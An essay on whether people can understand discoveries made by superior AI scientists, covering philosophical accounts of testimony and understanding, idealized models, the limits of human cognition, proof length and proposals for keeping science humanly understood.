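A defender of Zagzebski could reply that the fan and the boxer did the work earlier, when they acquired their skills, and that testimony supplied only the last piece. Boyd answers that knowledge works the same way. The tourist could not have learned the way to the tower without knowing what "left" and "right" mean, yet nobody concludes that the passer-by gave her only the groundwork for knowledge. The two sides largely agree about what happens in the hearer's mind, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what to call it.

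Boyd's distinction helps predict which of a machine's findings people could understand just by being told about them. A mathematician used to factoring polynomials may need only to be told that Alpöge's map multiplies a linear expression by a quadratic one to see why three points end up in the same place. Nobody has found a similarly short explanation for the gravitational-wave detectors that Krenn's algorithms designed. Boyd concedes that testimony may not be enough when something is difficult for the hearer, and new concepts, which would be the clearest sign of a superior scientist, are difficult for everyone at first.

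### Newton's angel and Watson's detective

Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers imagine an extreme case of a superior source, an angel who tells Isaac Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton, who is devout and considers the angel infallible, believes it. He has now heard the central idea of general relativity two centuries early, but he can't use it, because he lacks the mathematics to calculate an orbit from it or even to say what it would mean for space-time to curve.

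Malfatti uses this case to support her account, on which understanding a fact means making it fit with everything else one believes. A fact may fail to fit because nothing led the person to expect it, because it contradicts her other beliefs, or because it is unconnected to them. The angel's message contradicts Newton's physics and is unconnected to anything he could use to draw a conclusion. A good explainer would find out what the hearer already believes and choose the next statement accordingly. With Newton, that might mean first spending several years on the geometry of curved surfaces.

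Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, argues that such guidance can cover every step. Sherlock Holmes concludes that a woman found dead in London had travelled from Cardiff within the last three hours, and Dr Watson asks how he knows. Holmes explains that her coat is damp, but it has not rained in London. Her umbrella is dry, so the wind was too strong to open it. Her suitcase suggests that she travelled some distance, but her coat would have dried on a long journey. Only Cardiff had the right weather at the right distance. Watson now has the reasons himself, although he would never have found them alone. Malfatti concludes that people can owe their understanding mainly to somebody else, as a footballer may score mainly because of a teammate's brilliant pass.

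This answers the view that understanding must always be the hearer's own achievement, but not Hills's view that it requires certain abilities. Whether Watson understands depends on what he could do next, and hardly at all on who deserves the credit. If Holmes then learned that it had also rained in Oxford that afternoon, Watson should see without help that the argument for Cardiff had become weaker.

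Malfatti goes further with a second case, in which Holmes works out that an escaped orangutan killed a woman in a locked apartment. Watson follows the theory but takes Holmes's word that no other theory explains the evidence as well. Malfatti thinks Watson still understands the death. Mathematicians and physicists would often be in his position with a superior AI scientist, because they could follow its explanation but could not examine the thousands of alternatives it had rejected. Watson's understanding is real but fragile. If a new clue pointed to the neighbour, he could not tell whether the orangutan theory still held, because he never knew why Holmes had ruled the neighbour out.

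### Whether the speaker has to understand

Unlike Holmes, who understands the crimes he explains, a machine may not understand its findings, or believe anything at all. Lackey's best-known example suggests that a speaker's lack of belief need not prevent listeners from gaining knowledge. Stella, a devout teacher, rejects the theory of evolution on religious grounds, but considers it her duty to teach it and does so accurately from good sources. Her pupils come to know that humans and apes have a common ancestor, though Stella does not know this because she does not believe it. Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's words, whatever the speaker's state of mind.

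In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, Malfatti (2019) adapts the example to understanding. Lilith teaches a course on climate change, which she privately believes to be a natural process that will reverse itself. She has mastered the scientific theory and can say how its parts depend on one another, draw conclusions from it and predict what will happen to a glacier. Malfatti argues that Lilith understands the theory but not the climate, because she rejects the account that would explain it to her. Her pupils believe the theory on her word, so they come to understand the climate even though she does not.

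One objection is that Lilith only passes on what climate scientists already understand. Malfatti replies by giving her a sister who studies animal behaviour in India. The sister tells Lilith about a plague of rats in the south that other scientists have ignored. Lilith works out that, if the theory is right, rising temperatures and water shortages could have killed the cats that controlled the rats. If this is correct, her pupils are the first people to understand the plague.

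An AI system that explains a new result could be in Lilith's position, but only if it understands the theory it uses, because Malfatti's argument covers speakers who do. She also mentions in passing that hearers who already have some understanding can advance it using information from a speaker who has none. Physicists did this when they extracted a new principle from an experiment that a search program had designed without explaining anything.

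So a machine's lack of understanding does not stop people from understanding what it tells them, but it does make the answers to their questions less trustworthy. Malfatti accidentally illustrates this when, as evidence of Lilith's competence, she has Lilith tell a pupil that the seas are rising because sea ice is melting. Floating ice already displaces its own weight of water, so melting it hardly changes the sea level. The rise comes mostly from melting ice on land and from water expanding as it warms. A pupil who has watched ice cubes melt in a full glass might catch this mistake, but when the explanation is of a new discovery, there may be no pupil who knows enough to catch an error.

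### When the explanation is strictly false

Explainers sometimes deliberately say false things to help people follow. This makes it harder to say what people have learned than when an explainer only leaves things out. Omissions are harmless enough, since every explanation has them. For example, someone who blames a fire on the wiring without mentioning the dry weather has said nothing untrue.

Kinetic theory, as textbooks usually present it, contains several falsehoods. It assumes that molecules have no size and do not attract one another, and the simplest derivation of the gas law assumes that each molecule flies from wall to wall without hitting another. A molecule of air at normal pressure actually travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions. The philosopher Catherine Elgin says of the ideal gas, "There is no such gas", but she thinks that someone who has mastered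 the model understands something about real gases. If understanding had to consist entirely of true beliefs, she argues, much of the best science would provide none, because scientists constantly use models they know are false.

In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik defends deliberate distortions in science. She argues that the world is too complicated for people to take in whole, so a scientist picks out one causal pattern, such as the way pressure depends on temperature, and distorts whatever would obscure it. A more accurate model might be worse for this purpose because nobody could see the pattern in it. On her view, scientists have no general reason to remove these distortions later, because people with limited minds understand things partly through them.

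The opposing view is that understanding requires truth, and Malfatti gives a case that supports it. An amateur astronomer wonders why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards. Someone tells her that Mars travels on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre goes round the Earth on a larger one. Everything now fits together for her, and she feels that she understands. But she doesn't, because the explanation is false. Mars seems to move backwards because the Earth is overtaking it.

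Malfatti at first tries to exclude this case without requiring truth. She requires that a person's beliefs lead to successful predictions and agree with what the experts around them believe. This would exclude the astronomer today, but most astronomers in 1400 would have met both conditions. In her 2021 paper, Malfatti adds that most of what a person believes because of a model must be at least approximately true, even if the model itself is not.

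The philosopher Michael Strevens offers a way to get a true belief from a false model. He reads the statement that molecules never collide as an indirect way of saying that collisions make no difference to the gas law. He is right that they make no difference, because two colliding molecules exchange momentum without changing the total, so another molecule delivers the push that one of them would have given the wall.

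The other falsehoods are harmless only while the gas is thin. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals published a more accurate law, which can be written as

(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT

where b represents the room that each molecule takes up and a the strength of the attraction between molecules. When the volume V is large for the number of molecules N, both corrections are small, and the equation becomes the ideal gas law, PV = NkT. For carbon dioxide at one atmosphere and 27 °C, each correction is below 1%.

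A person who took the simple story literally would do well on some what-if questions and badly on others:

| What if someone … | The simple story implies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| doubles the temperature in kelvin of a thin gas in a closed cylinder? | The pressure doubles. | The pressure very nearly doubles. |
| opens a bottle of perfume five metres away in still air? | The scent arrives in about a hundredth of a second. | Without air currents, it takes more than a week. |
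| squeezes carbon dioxide at 27 °C until the ideal gas law gives 123 atmospheres? | The pressure is 123 atmospheres. | The pressure is about half that, and with a little more squeezing the gas begins to turn into liquid. |

In 1858 the Dutch meteorologist C. H. D. Buys Ballot objected to kinetic theory because gases mix slowly. Rudolf Clausius answered him by adding the collisions between molecules that are missing from the simple account. Carbon dioxide turns into a liquid because its molecules attract one another, so a gas without attraction could never liquefy.

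The ideal gas model therefore gives people an understanding of pressure in thin gases, but anyone who relies on it for perfume or fire extinguishers has a story without understanding. The model is right about the cause of pressure, which is the impact of moving molecules, whereas the epicycles are wrong about the cause of the planetary motion they are supposed to explain. Elgin and her opponents can accept this and still disagree about whether the falsehood is part of what the physicist understands.

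A superior AI scientist that simplifies its findings should say which parts of the simplified version are false and which questions those parts would lead people to answer wrongly. Malfatti notes that someone who understands a model better can help others sort its realistic parts from its fictional ones. Physicists found the limits of the ideal gas model by experiment, but people who learned a theory from an AI might not know which experiment to try unless the AI told them where the theory's simplifications fail.

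### Telling grasp from the feeling of it

A feeling of understanding, like the amateur astronomer's about Mars, can be misleading. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of these devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, which suggests that they had overestimated what they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the **illusion of explanatory depth**. It was much weaker, or absent, when people judged their knowledge of film plots or of procedures such as baking biscuits.

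A device can create an illusion of understanding because people can see its parts and easily mistake that for knowing how they work. Other people's understanding can have a similar effect. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told participants about invented phenomena, such as a rock that glows, without explaining them. Participants rated their own understanding slightly higher if they had read that scientists could explain the phenomenon than if they had read that scientists could not. The difference disappeared when participants read that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. An AI system that can explain almost anything on request might produce the same effect continually.

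The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied this research to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warn that scientists who rely on AI may overestimate how well they understand a phenomenon. These scientists may also believe they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. The argument is based on older psychology rather than an experiment on scientists, but later experiments with other users of AI support parts of it.

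Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to help solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about 3 points better than earlier test-takers had without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In Bastani and colleagues' study of Turkish students, those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less.

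People can sometimes tell when they have learned less. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) had people learn about a topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, and then write advice for someone else. Those who read the summary wrote shorter and more generic advice, and they also reported having learned less. All these experiments involved ordinary users or students and models that are now old. None tested whether professional scientists can tell when they have understood a machine's discovery.

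A scientist can apply Rozenblit and Keil's method to herself by closing the conversation with the AI system and writing out the explanation from memory, step by step. She can also write down her answer to a what-if question before asking the system. Both methods take little effort and counter the illusion of understanding directly, because she has to work without the source that makes the explanation feel like her own.

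Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, distinguish the ability to explain a claim from the ability to challenge it. They think people will often still be able to explain what AI systems find, but relying too heavily on those systems can easily erode people's ability to challenge the findings. Researchers could test for this by making one step of a machine's explanation false and seeing whether experts who say they understand the explanation notice. An expert who accepts the altered version as readily as the original probably trusted the machine at that step.

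## Whether some explanations would be beyond human minds

An expert who misses a false step in a machine's explanation may only need more time to study it, but some explanations might be beyond any person's grasp. In *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagines a future in which human scientists face this problem. Nobody has sent the journal a report of original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, have taken over science and share their findings by digital transfer between brains. Journals print translations of these findings into human language, but the translations puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

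Some human scientists leave the field and others turn to interpretation. They decipher old metahuman papers, take appliances apart to find the physical principles behind them, and study a metahuman particle collider from a distance, using a neutrino detector that they also can't explain. They make some progress, and experiments have recently confirmed one reading of a ten-year-old work on genetics.

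The story assumes that metahuman findings don't fit into human language. It also assumes that adults cannot become metahumans, because the therapy only works before an embryo's brain begins to form. No metahuman in the story tries to teach people, for example by setting exercises, so some of people's puzzlement might come from a lack of teaching.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any finding could be permanently out of reach. Physics Today's *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review of his book of that name, gives its theme as the unlimited problem-solving ability of reason in search of explanations. Deutsch calls people **universal explainers**, meaning that they can explain anything that has an explanation. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked him why he expects AI systems to be no more fundamentally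 intelligent than people. His argument is roughly this:

1. A brain is a general computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program.
2. General computers differ only in speed and memory.
3. People can use technology to increase both.
4. Whatever another mind does when it grasps an explanation, a general computer could do too.
5. People can therefore grasp any explanation that any other mind can.

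The first two steps are standard computer science. An old laptop can run the same programs as a supercomputer, only more slowly, if it has enough storage. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can follow the same instructions by hand. The fourth step draws support from Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Quanta Magazine (2015) gives a supernova and the formation of a black hole as examples, and a metahuman's brain would be another.

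The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand things that people cannot, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes cannot. Deutsch replies that any special hardware in an alien brain would still be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals, and that an artificial device could send the same signals to a human brain.

Patel objected that many American adults cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch thinks such people lack ideas or motivation rather than capacity, except in cases of brain damage. He mentioned a man who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to learn it. Patel was not persuaded, but science does not need everyone to be able to learn a new theory. A few experts who understand it can use it and teach others.

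### The case for cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind **cognitively closed** to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand the theory. The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar distinction between problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. In an example he often uses, a rat can learn many mazes, but no amount of training will teach it one in which it must turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky argues that people are also animals with a particular kind of brain. The inborn structure that lets children learn a language so quickly presumably makes other things hard or impossible for them to learn.

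McGinn's main candidate for a closed subject is how the brain produces consciousness. People learn about their experiences only by looking inward and about their brain cells only by examining brains, and McGinn thinks neither source could supply a concept of whatever links the two. He does not think the link is supernatural, and a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that animals that cannot understand an answer cannot understand the question either. Rats, for example, are not puzzled by prime numbers, but people can ask how brains produce experience. This counts somewhat against the idea that some explanations are beyond human minds, but people can ask a question without being able to follow the answer, as when a five-year-old asks why the sky is blue.

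Past scientific success is weaker evidence for Deutsch's view than it looks. A contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that people could not notice an idea they were unable to think. A superior AI scientist might produce a theory that kept making correct predictions in new areas, but that generations of able students with good teachers failed to learn. That would be evidence of an idea beyond human minds, though never conclusive, because the next teacher might succeed.

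### Running every step and grasping the whole

Chess programs have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces and stored it in databases. In some of these positions, one side can force checkmate but needs more than 500 moves. Anyone playing that side can win by looking up each move, but even a grandmaster doing this may have no idea what most of the moves are for.

People can also grasp a result without working through the steps. The number 7¹⁰⁰⁰ has 846 digits, and multiplying it out by hand would take days. But 7⁴ is 2,401, which ends in 1, so every power of 7⁴ also ends in 1. That includes 7¹⁰⁰⁰, because 1,000 is a multiple of 4. De Regt and Dieks's criterion for an intelligible theory requires this ability to recognise consequences without exact calculation, whereas the first step of Deutsch's argument establishes only the ability to calculate.

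Another contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines trying to explain to his kindergarten self how a branch of algebra applies to semiconductors. The child could have learned to perform each operation on the symbols, but he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it, and if he forgot a step, he could not have worked it out again.

Deutsch answers the problem of memory by noting that people have used pencil and paper for centuries to understand things they could not hold in their heads. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The same contributor accepts the remark but points out that Einstein took the important points from the page back into his mind, where he could reason with them. Someone who spent a thousand lifetimes simulating an alien physicist on paper would be more like the man in Searle's Chinese room, who follows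 every rule without understanding anything.

Deutsch's fourth step would require a person to run the alien's way of thinking as part of her own mind, so that she grasps an explanation as the alien does. Paper would not be enough, because she would need extra memory that worked as smoothly as the memory she was born with. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the third step, that technology can extend a mind.

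Unless people can extend their speed and memory, these limits can be as restrictive as a limit on concepts. The fastest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 billion years to repeat one second of that work, more than twice the age of the universe.

### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Logicians can prove one fact that bears on this question. Take a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem n symbols long had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any given statement is provable:

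1. Count the symbols in the statement and calculate f(n).
2. List every string of symbols up to that length.
3. Check whether any of the strings is a proof of the statement.
4. If one is, answer "provable". If none is, answer "not provable".

An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so no real computer could search them all, though the search would finish in principle. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that when proofs can be any length, no program can decide, even in principle, whether a statement is provable. Some statements say that a particular program eventually stops. If the program does stop, the system can prove this by writing out the whole run. So if the system never proves a false statement of this kind, a program that decided what is provable could also decide which programs stop, and Turing had shown that no program can do that. A longer argument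 covers all consistent systems that can prove statements about program runs in this way.

It follows that no such function f exists. For any computable limit, even 10 to the power of 10ⁿ, some theorems have only longer proofs.

Kurt Gödel's work, also from the 1930s, supplies a short example:

*This statement has no proof in the system with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.*

A formal system of arithmetic can express the statement "This statement has no proof in this system shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If the statement had such a proof, checking that proof would also prove the statement false within the system, which would be a contradiction. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, so the statement is true. It can also be proved in the system, by going through every shorter string and showing that none is a proof. But any proof needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe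 contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The argument in the last paragraph shows in a few lines that the statement is true, without the enormous proof. It assumes that the system is consistent, which cannot be proved within the system itself. If we add that assumption as an axiom, the statement has a proof of reasonable length. Gödel found that no computable function bounds how much moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs.

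The theorem on proof length does not show which theorems have enormous proofs, and Gödel's example is a statement about its own proofs. Mathematicians usually choose questions that connect to things they already understand, so the theorems they care about may rarely have enormous proofs, though nobody has shown that they never do. A proof of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols would also be as useless to an AI system as to a person. The theorem does not show whether many important theorems have proofs that are short enough for machines but too long for people, which is the question that matters for human understanding.

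### How new concepts shorten proofs

Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain. A program that tries arrangements one at a time would have a huge number to check, since even the full board has 12,988,816 complete coverings. But every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Someone who never thought to consider the squares' colours could check the program's list for years and conclude that the result has no simple explanation.

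Lemmas shorten proofs too. A chain of 30 lemmas, each ten lines long and each using the one before it twice, takes up 300 lines. If an author wrote out every lemma in full each time it was used, the first would appear 2²⁹ times, or about 537 million times. A formal proof may therefore be long only because its author hasn't found the right lemmas.

The readable edition of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis cut the time it takes to read the proof from about fourteen years to about three months.

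Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the large reduction in code came only when the team at Anthropic and Claude rewrote and reorganised the proof. Volunteers used automatic tools to remove everything the final theorems did not need, but this cut the code by at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument needs only 6.6% of the original code, and the rest builds the tools for it, including much established theory that Lean's library lacked.

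The proof's original length was a poor measure of how long it had to be. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called his figure of more than 250,000 pages for the prose version a joke. The true length was 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he had deliberately let the Lean proof grow because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and he expected most of it to be unnecessary. Jay had used the larger figure to estimate that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310. Both estimates are rough because compact code packs more into each line.

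According to Rubinstein, the theorems in the original release depend on 1,484,729 declarations, which are named items such as definitions and lemmas. Nobody can keep that many in mind, so a reader needs to know which few matter most to the argument. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation that leaves one arithmetic bound unproved, and that bound may contain most of the difficulty. Still, it took less than two weeks to get from 17 million uncommented lines to an outline with one clearly marked gap, which is early evidence against the view that this proof is beyond human understanding.

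### Krenn's growing doubt

In 2022 Krenn and colleagues believed that a machine should always be able to pass on its understanding to people, even if that understanding goes far beyond what experts know today. They expected machines to use better ways of presenting data, such as sound, because hearing is good at detecting patterns that repeat over time. They also mentioned a brain-computer interface, which they admitted was futuristic. But they gave no argument that such methods would work for every explanation.

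By 2026, Krenn and Champion were less confident. They call Chiang's story prophetic and believe science is about to enter such a world. People need simplified models because their memory and speed are limited, but an advanced system might develop models beyond human capabilities. Krenn and Champion are therefore unsure whether people will ever fully understand a superhuman system's solutions the way the system does. They expect more cases like the gravitational-wave detectors, whose designs physicists could confirm but not explain.

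The newer position is still milder than Chiang's story. People who can't understand a solution exactly as the machine does might still learn a simplified explanation that lets them predict what happens when they change a part. Krenn and Champion also propose a Teacher AI, which would make little sense if they thought teaching was hopeless.

### Dividing the work, better notation and enhanced minds

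Scientists already work with things that no single person fully understands. Krenn and Champion note that hundreds of researchers designed today's gravitational-wave detectors over two or three decades. The engineer who hangs the mirrors needs to know how much power the laser delivers, but not how the laser works. In the same way, a hundred mathematicians could divide up the original Riemann proof and finish reading it in about seven weeks.

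Dividing an explanation among specialists works if a few facts are enough to connect one person's part with the next. It works badly if a design is better because of how all its parts act together, since each specialist may then understand a component while nobody understands why the whole is better. The group could still build and repair the design. It is harder to say whether the group understands it, but no member could work out the effect of a large change without a computer.

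Better notation can help one person understand more of an explanation. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 as twenty equations. About twenty years later, Oliver Heaviside used vectors to rewrite its core as four. In that form, students can see that a changing magnetic field produces an electric field and a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. The graphs that Theseus uses similarly make experiments with photons easier to understand.

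But notation can only bring out a pattern that exists. Suppose a disease depends on 1,000 genes, and the effect of each gene depends on every other. If each of the 499,500 pairs of genes has its own unrelated effect, no notation will reduce them to a few. A doctor could understand the general form of this model but would have to calculate the effect of changing one gene. An AI system could store the effects of all the pairs and answer at once. If it also had to calculate every answer, the theory would not be intelligible to the machine either, and people would not be missing any deeper understanding. An explanation beyond human minds would need a pattern that the machine can use as a person uses the colours of the chessboard, but that is too large or too strange for any person to take in.

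Deutsch answers that minds can be enhanced. The contributor who imagined his kindergarten self agrees that if someone slowly added hardware to his brain, and it came to feel like part of his own mind, his future self could understand anything. But that future self could not necessarily explain it to him as he is now. So even if Deutsch is right that enhanced people could understand anything, McGinn and Chomsky may still be right that some explanations are beyond people with their present brains.

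Nobody can yet extend a mind in this way. Existing brain implants can help paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they don't give anyone a larger working memory. In Chiang's story, the narrator hopes for a therapy that would gradually raise ordinary adults to the metahumans' level. He thinks the possibility alone justifies continuing human research, because the metahumans might never think to look for such a therapy. People who work with AI scientists could at least ask them to look for one.

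## What is lost when results are used but not understood

Some explanations may be beyond human minds, but others are missing because people could use the result without them. In October 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, gave a patient ether so that a surgeon could remove a tumour from his neck without pain. Within three months surgeons in London and Paris were using ether too, though none knew how it worked. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton separately found that substances that dissolve well in olive oil tend to be strong anaesthetics, which suggested that they act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Since the 1980s most evidence has pointed to proteins instead, and scientists still can't say exactly how these drugs remove consciousness. If doctors had waited for an explanation, they would have gone on operating without anaesthetics for well over a century.

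The delay in explaining anaesthetics also put patients at risk. Some healthy patients died suddenly under chloroform, beginning with 15-year-old Hannah Greener in 1848. Doctors argued for decades about whether it stopped the breathing or the heart. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed in experiments on cats that light doses could set off a fatal heart rhythm, so an anaesthetist who gave too little out of caution might have made a death more likely. Doctors could already tell from counts of deaths that ether was safer, and choose it for that reason, but they needed an explanation to see why a light dose of chloroform could be fatal.

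### Heidari and Mohseni's argument

Many arguments for keeping people in science rest on AI's mistakes, so they weaken as models improve. Heidari and Mohseni, writing in October 2026, assume that AI does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less wasted effort. They imagine an oracle much like Krenn's and agree that people should use its answers. But nobody could explain why the oracle's vaccine worked, or continue the research if they lost the oracle.

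In their view, one indispensable aim of science is **durable collective human understanding**, a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works. "Collective" means that no single person has to grasp everything, provided that the members together can explain and contest what the community claims. "Durable" means that each new generation of researchers acquires this ability, which an archive of results can't guarantee. (Heidari discloses that the wording of the definition began as a suggestion from Claude. Their own rules allow this, because the two of them can defend it.)

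One of the three reasons they give for the aim is that understanding is worth having for its own sake. If two societies had the same medicines and machines, many people would rather live in the one that knows why the stars shine. That preference doesn't settle how much a society should give up for the knowledge.

People who know why something works can also notice when it is about to fail. From 1795 the British navy prevented scurvy by giving sailors lemon juice, though nobody knew that the juice supplied vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of it. Steamships had made voyages so short that hardly anyone noticed the difference until scurvy broke out on an Arctic expedition in 1875. Some doctors later decided that tainted meat caused the disease.

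A sufficiently accurate AI might have warned the navy. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a system's past accuracy does not guarantee that it will be accurate in new areas or that it pursues people's goals, and that confirming either requires a check that does not depend entirely on such systems. On their own assumption, however, human critics would usually be wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 of a machine's claims is false, and human experts reject 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. Only about one in 60 of their objections would be right. Rejecting every claim they objected to would make science worse, but the objections would still help people decide what to test, because a disputed claim would be about 16 times as likely to be false as the average claim.

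The remaining reason is that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest what they don't understand. Voters deciding whether to build a dam need to know which valley it will flood, though not how its turbines work. Their vote is close to a formality if only the system that proposed the dam can tell whether the flood forecast is right.

Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test for when scientists may delegate a task to AI. First, the scientists' community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean, even if an AI that knew everyone's values perfectly might choose better questions. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election, where even a certain prediction of the result would not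 replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

### The objection that slower cures cost lives

If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human understanding would kill people. Heidari and Mohseni answer that their framework governs what scientists record as understood, not what doctors may use. Once a drug has passed clinical trials, doctors could prescribe it while researchers work out why it works, as happened with anaesthetics and is still happening with lithium.

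This answers most of the objection, but Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent finding another. Whether it is well spent depends partly on how often explanations lead to new treatments, which they don't estimate.

They also allow an exception for emergencies, in which researchers may leave even the investigation and interpretation to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically to allow it, the researchers must disclose it, and explaining the results must take priority afterwards. The democratic decision could be slow. If cases in an epidemic double every week, they grow sixteenfold during four weeks of deliberation, so a parliament would have to agree on the criteria in advance.

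### The objection that trusting experts is normal

Scientists already depend on work they cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig illustrated this with a physics paper that had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues got particular numbers. Almassi notes in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) that Hardwig repeatedly said he believed many things for which he had no evidence himself. If a physicist may rely on 98 co-authors in this way, it is not obvious why she may not rely on an AI system.

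According to Heidari and Mohseni, the difference is that someone among the 98 understands each number and can answer questions about it. When nobody understands a machine's output, the community as a whole has a gap in its understanding. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a related problem with trust. Philosophers largely agree that scientists who depend on one another need trust, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do, which an opaque AI system cannot.

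Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that scientists who rely on an opaque system such as AlphaFold 2 need it to be reliable but don't need to trust it. Researchers must have shown by experiment that the system is reliable for the use in question, and other scientists must be able to trust those researchers. Durán (2025) also bases belief in an algorithm's outputs on its reliability, which comes from many practices in specifying, coding, using and maintaining it.

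Ortmann's standard works well for a biologist who looks up an ordinary protein, because experimenters have measured many similar structures. It is less useful for a new kind of result that nobody can measure independently. Heidari and Mohseni concede that reliability may be enough for knowledge. They disagree with Ortmann mainly about whether scientists should also want something more.

### The objection that AI systems could be members

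If AI systems can generate, explain and criticise claims, scientists could count them as members of the scientific community, which would then understand whatever the systems understand. In *Science Needs Scientists*, Georgescu argues that a theory becomes intelligible only when scientists acquire the skills to use it, so human investigators still have to take part. A reader asked in reply what human scientists have that another layer of AI tools would lack. If understanding is defined purely by behaviour, the tools could have everything that matters for understanding.

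Heidari and Mohseni hold that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when people have it, so they do not need to deny that machines understand. Their argument is somewhat circular, because defining the aim as human understanding excludes machines from the start. But the argument from self-government supports their view independently. If foreign economists ran a country's central bank flawlessly and no citizen could follow their reasoning, the policy might be excellent, but the citizens would have no way to judge it.

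Communities decide whom to admit and hold responsible, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities might one day admit AI systems. At present, an AI system has no reputation to lose, and colleagues can't sanction it as they would a person.

### The objection that science has always lost skills

Science still works even though few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when most scientists stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the statisticians who wrote the software. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can take over the whole research cycle, including the criticism through which people would notice its mistakes.

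Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help understood the library's concepts less well afterwards and were worse at finding faults in code, and they did not save a significant amount of time. This is evidence about how individuals learn, but a profession could lose skills more slowly, or keep them by training students differently. Heidari and Mohseni propose that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent, and that they be tested with oral examinations and live analyses.

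### Recording findings as verified or understood

To keep track of the gap, Heidari and Mohseni propose two categories. A **verified finding** has passed a check that the community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. An **understood finding** is a verified one that people can also explain, defend and contest. They add four rules:

- **Labelling.** A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any person can explain why it holds.
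- **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- **Building understanding.** Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- **Priority.** This work starts with findings on which many others depend, those whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, and those that bear on what people should pursue.

The rule on dependence would work best in mathematics, where it is already familiar. For decades number theorists wrote "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" at the start of a theorem, and the proof assistant Lean can list every earlier result that a formal proof uses. The rule would be harder to apply in biology, where a drug study may rely on a predicted structure, an AI system's choice of dose and several programs whose role nobody recorded.

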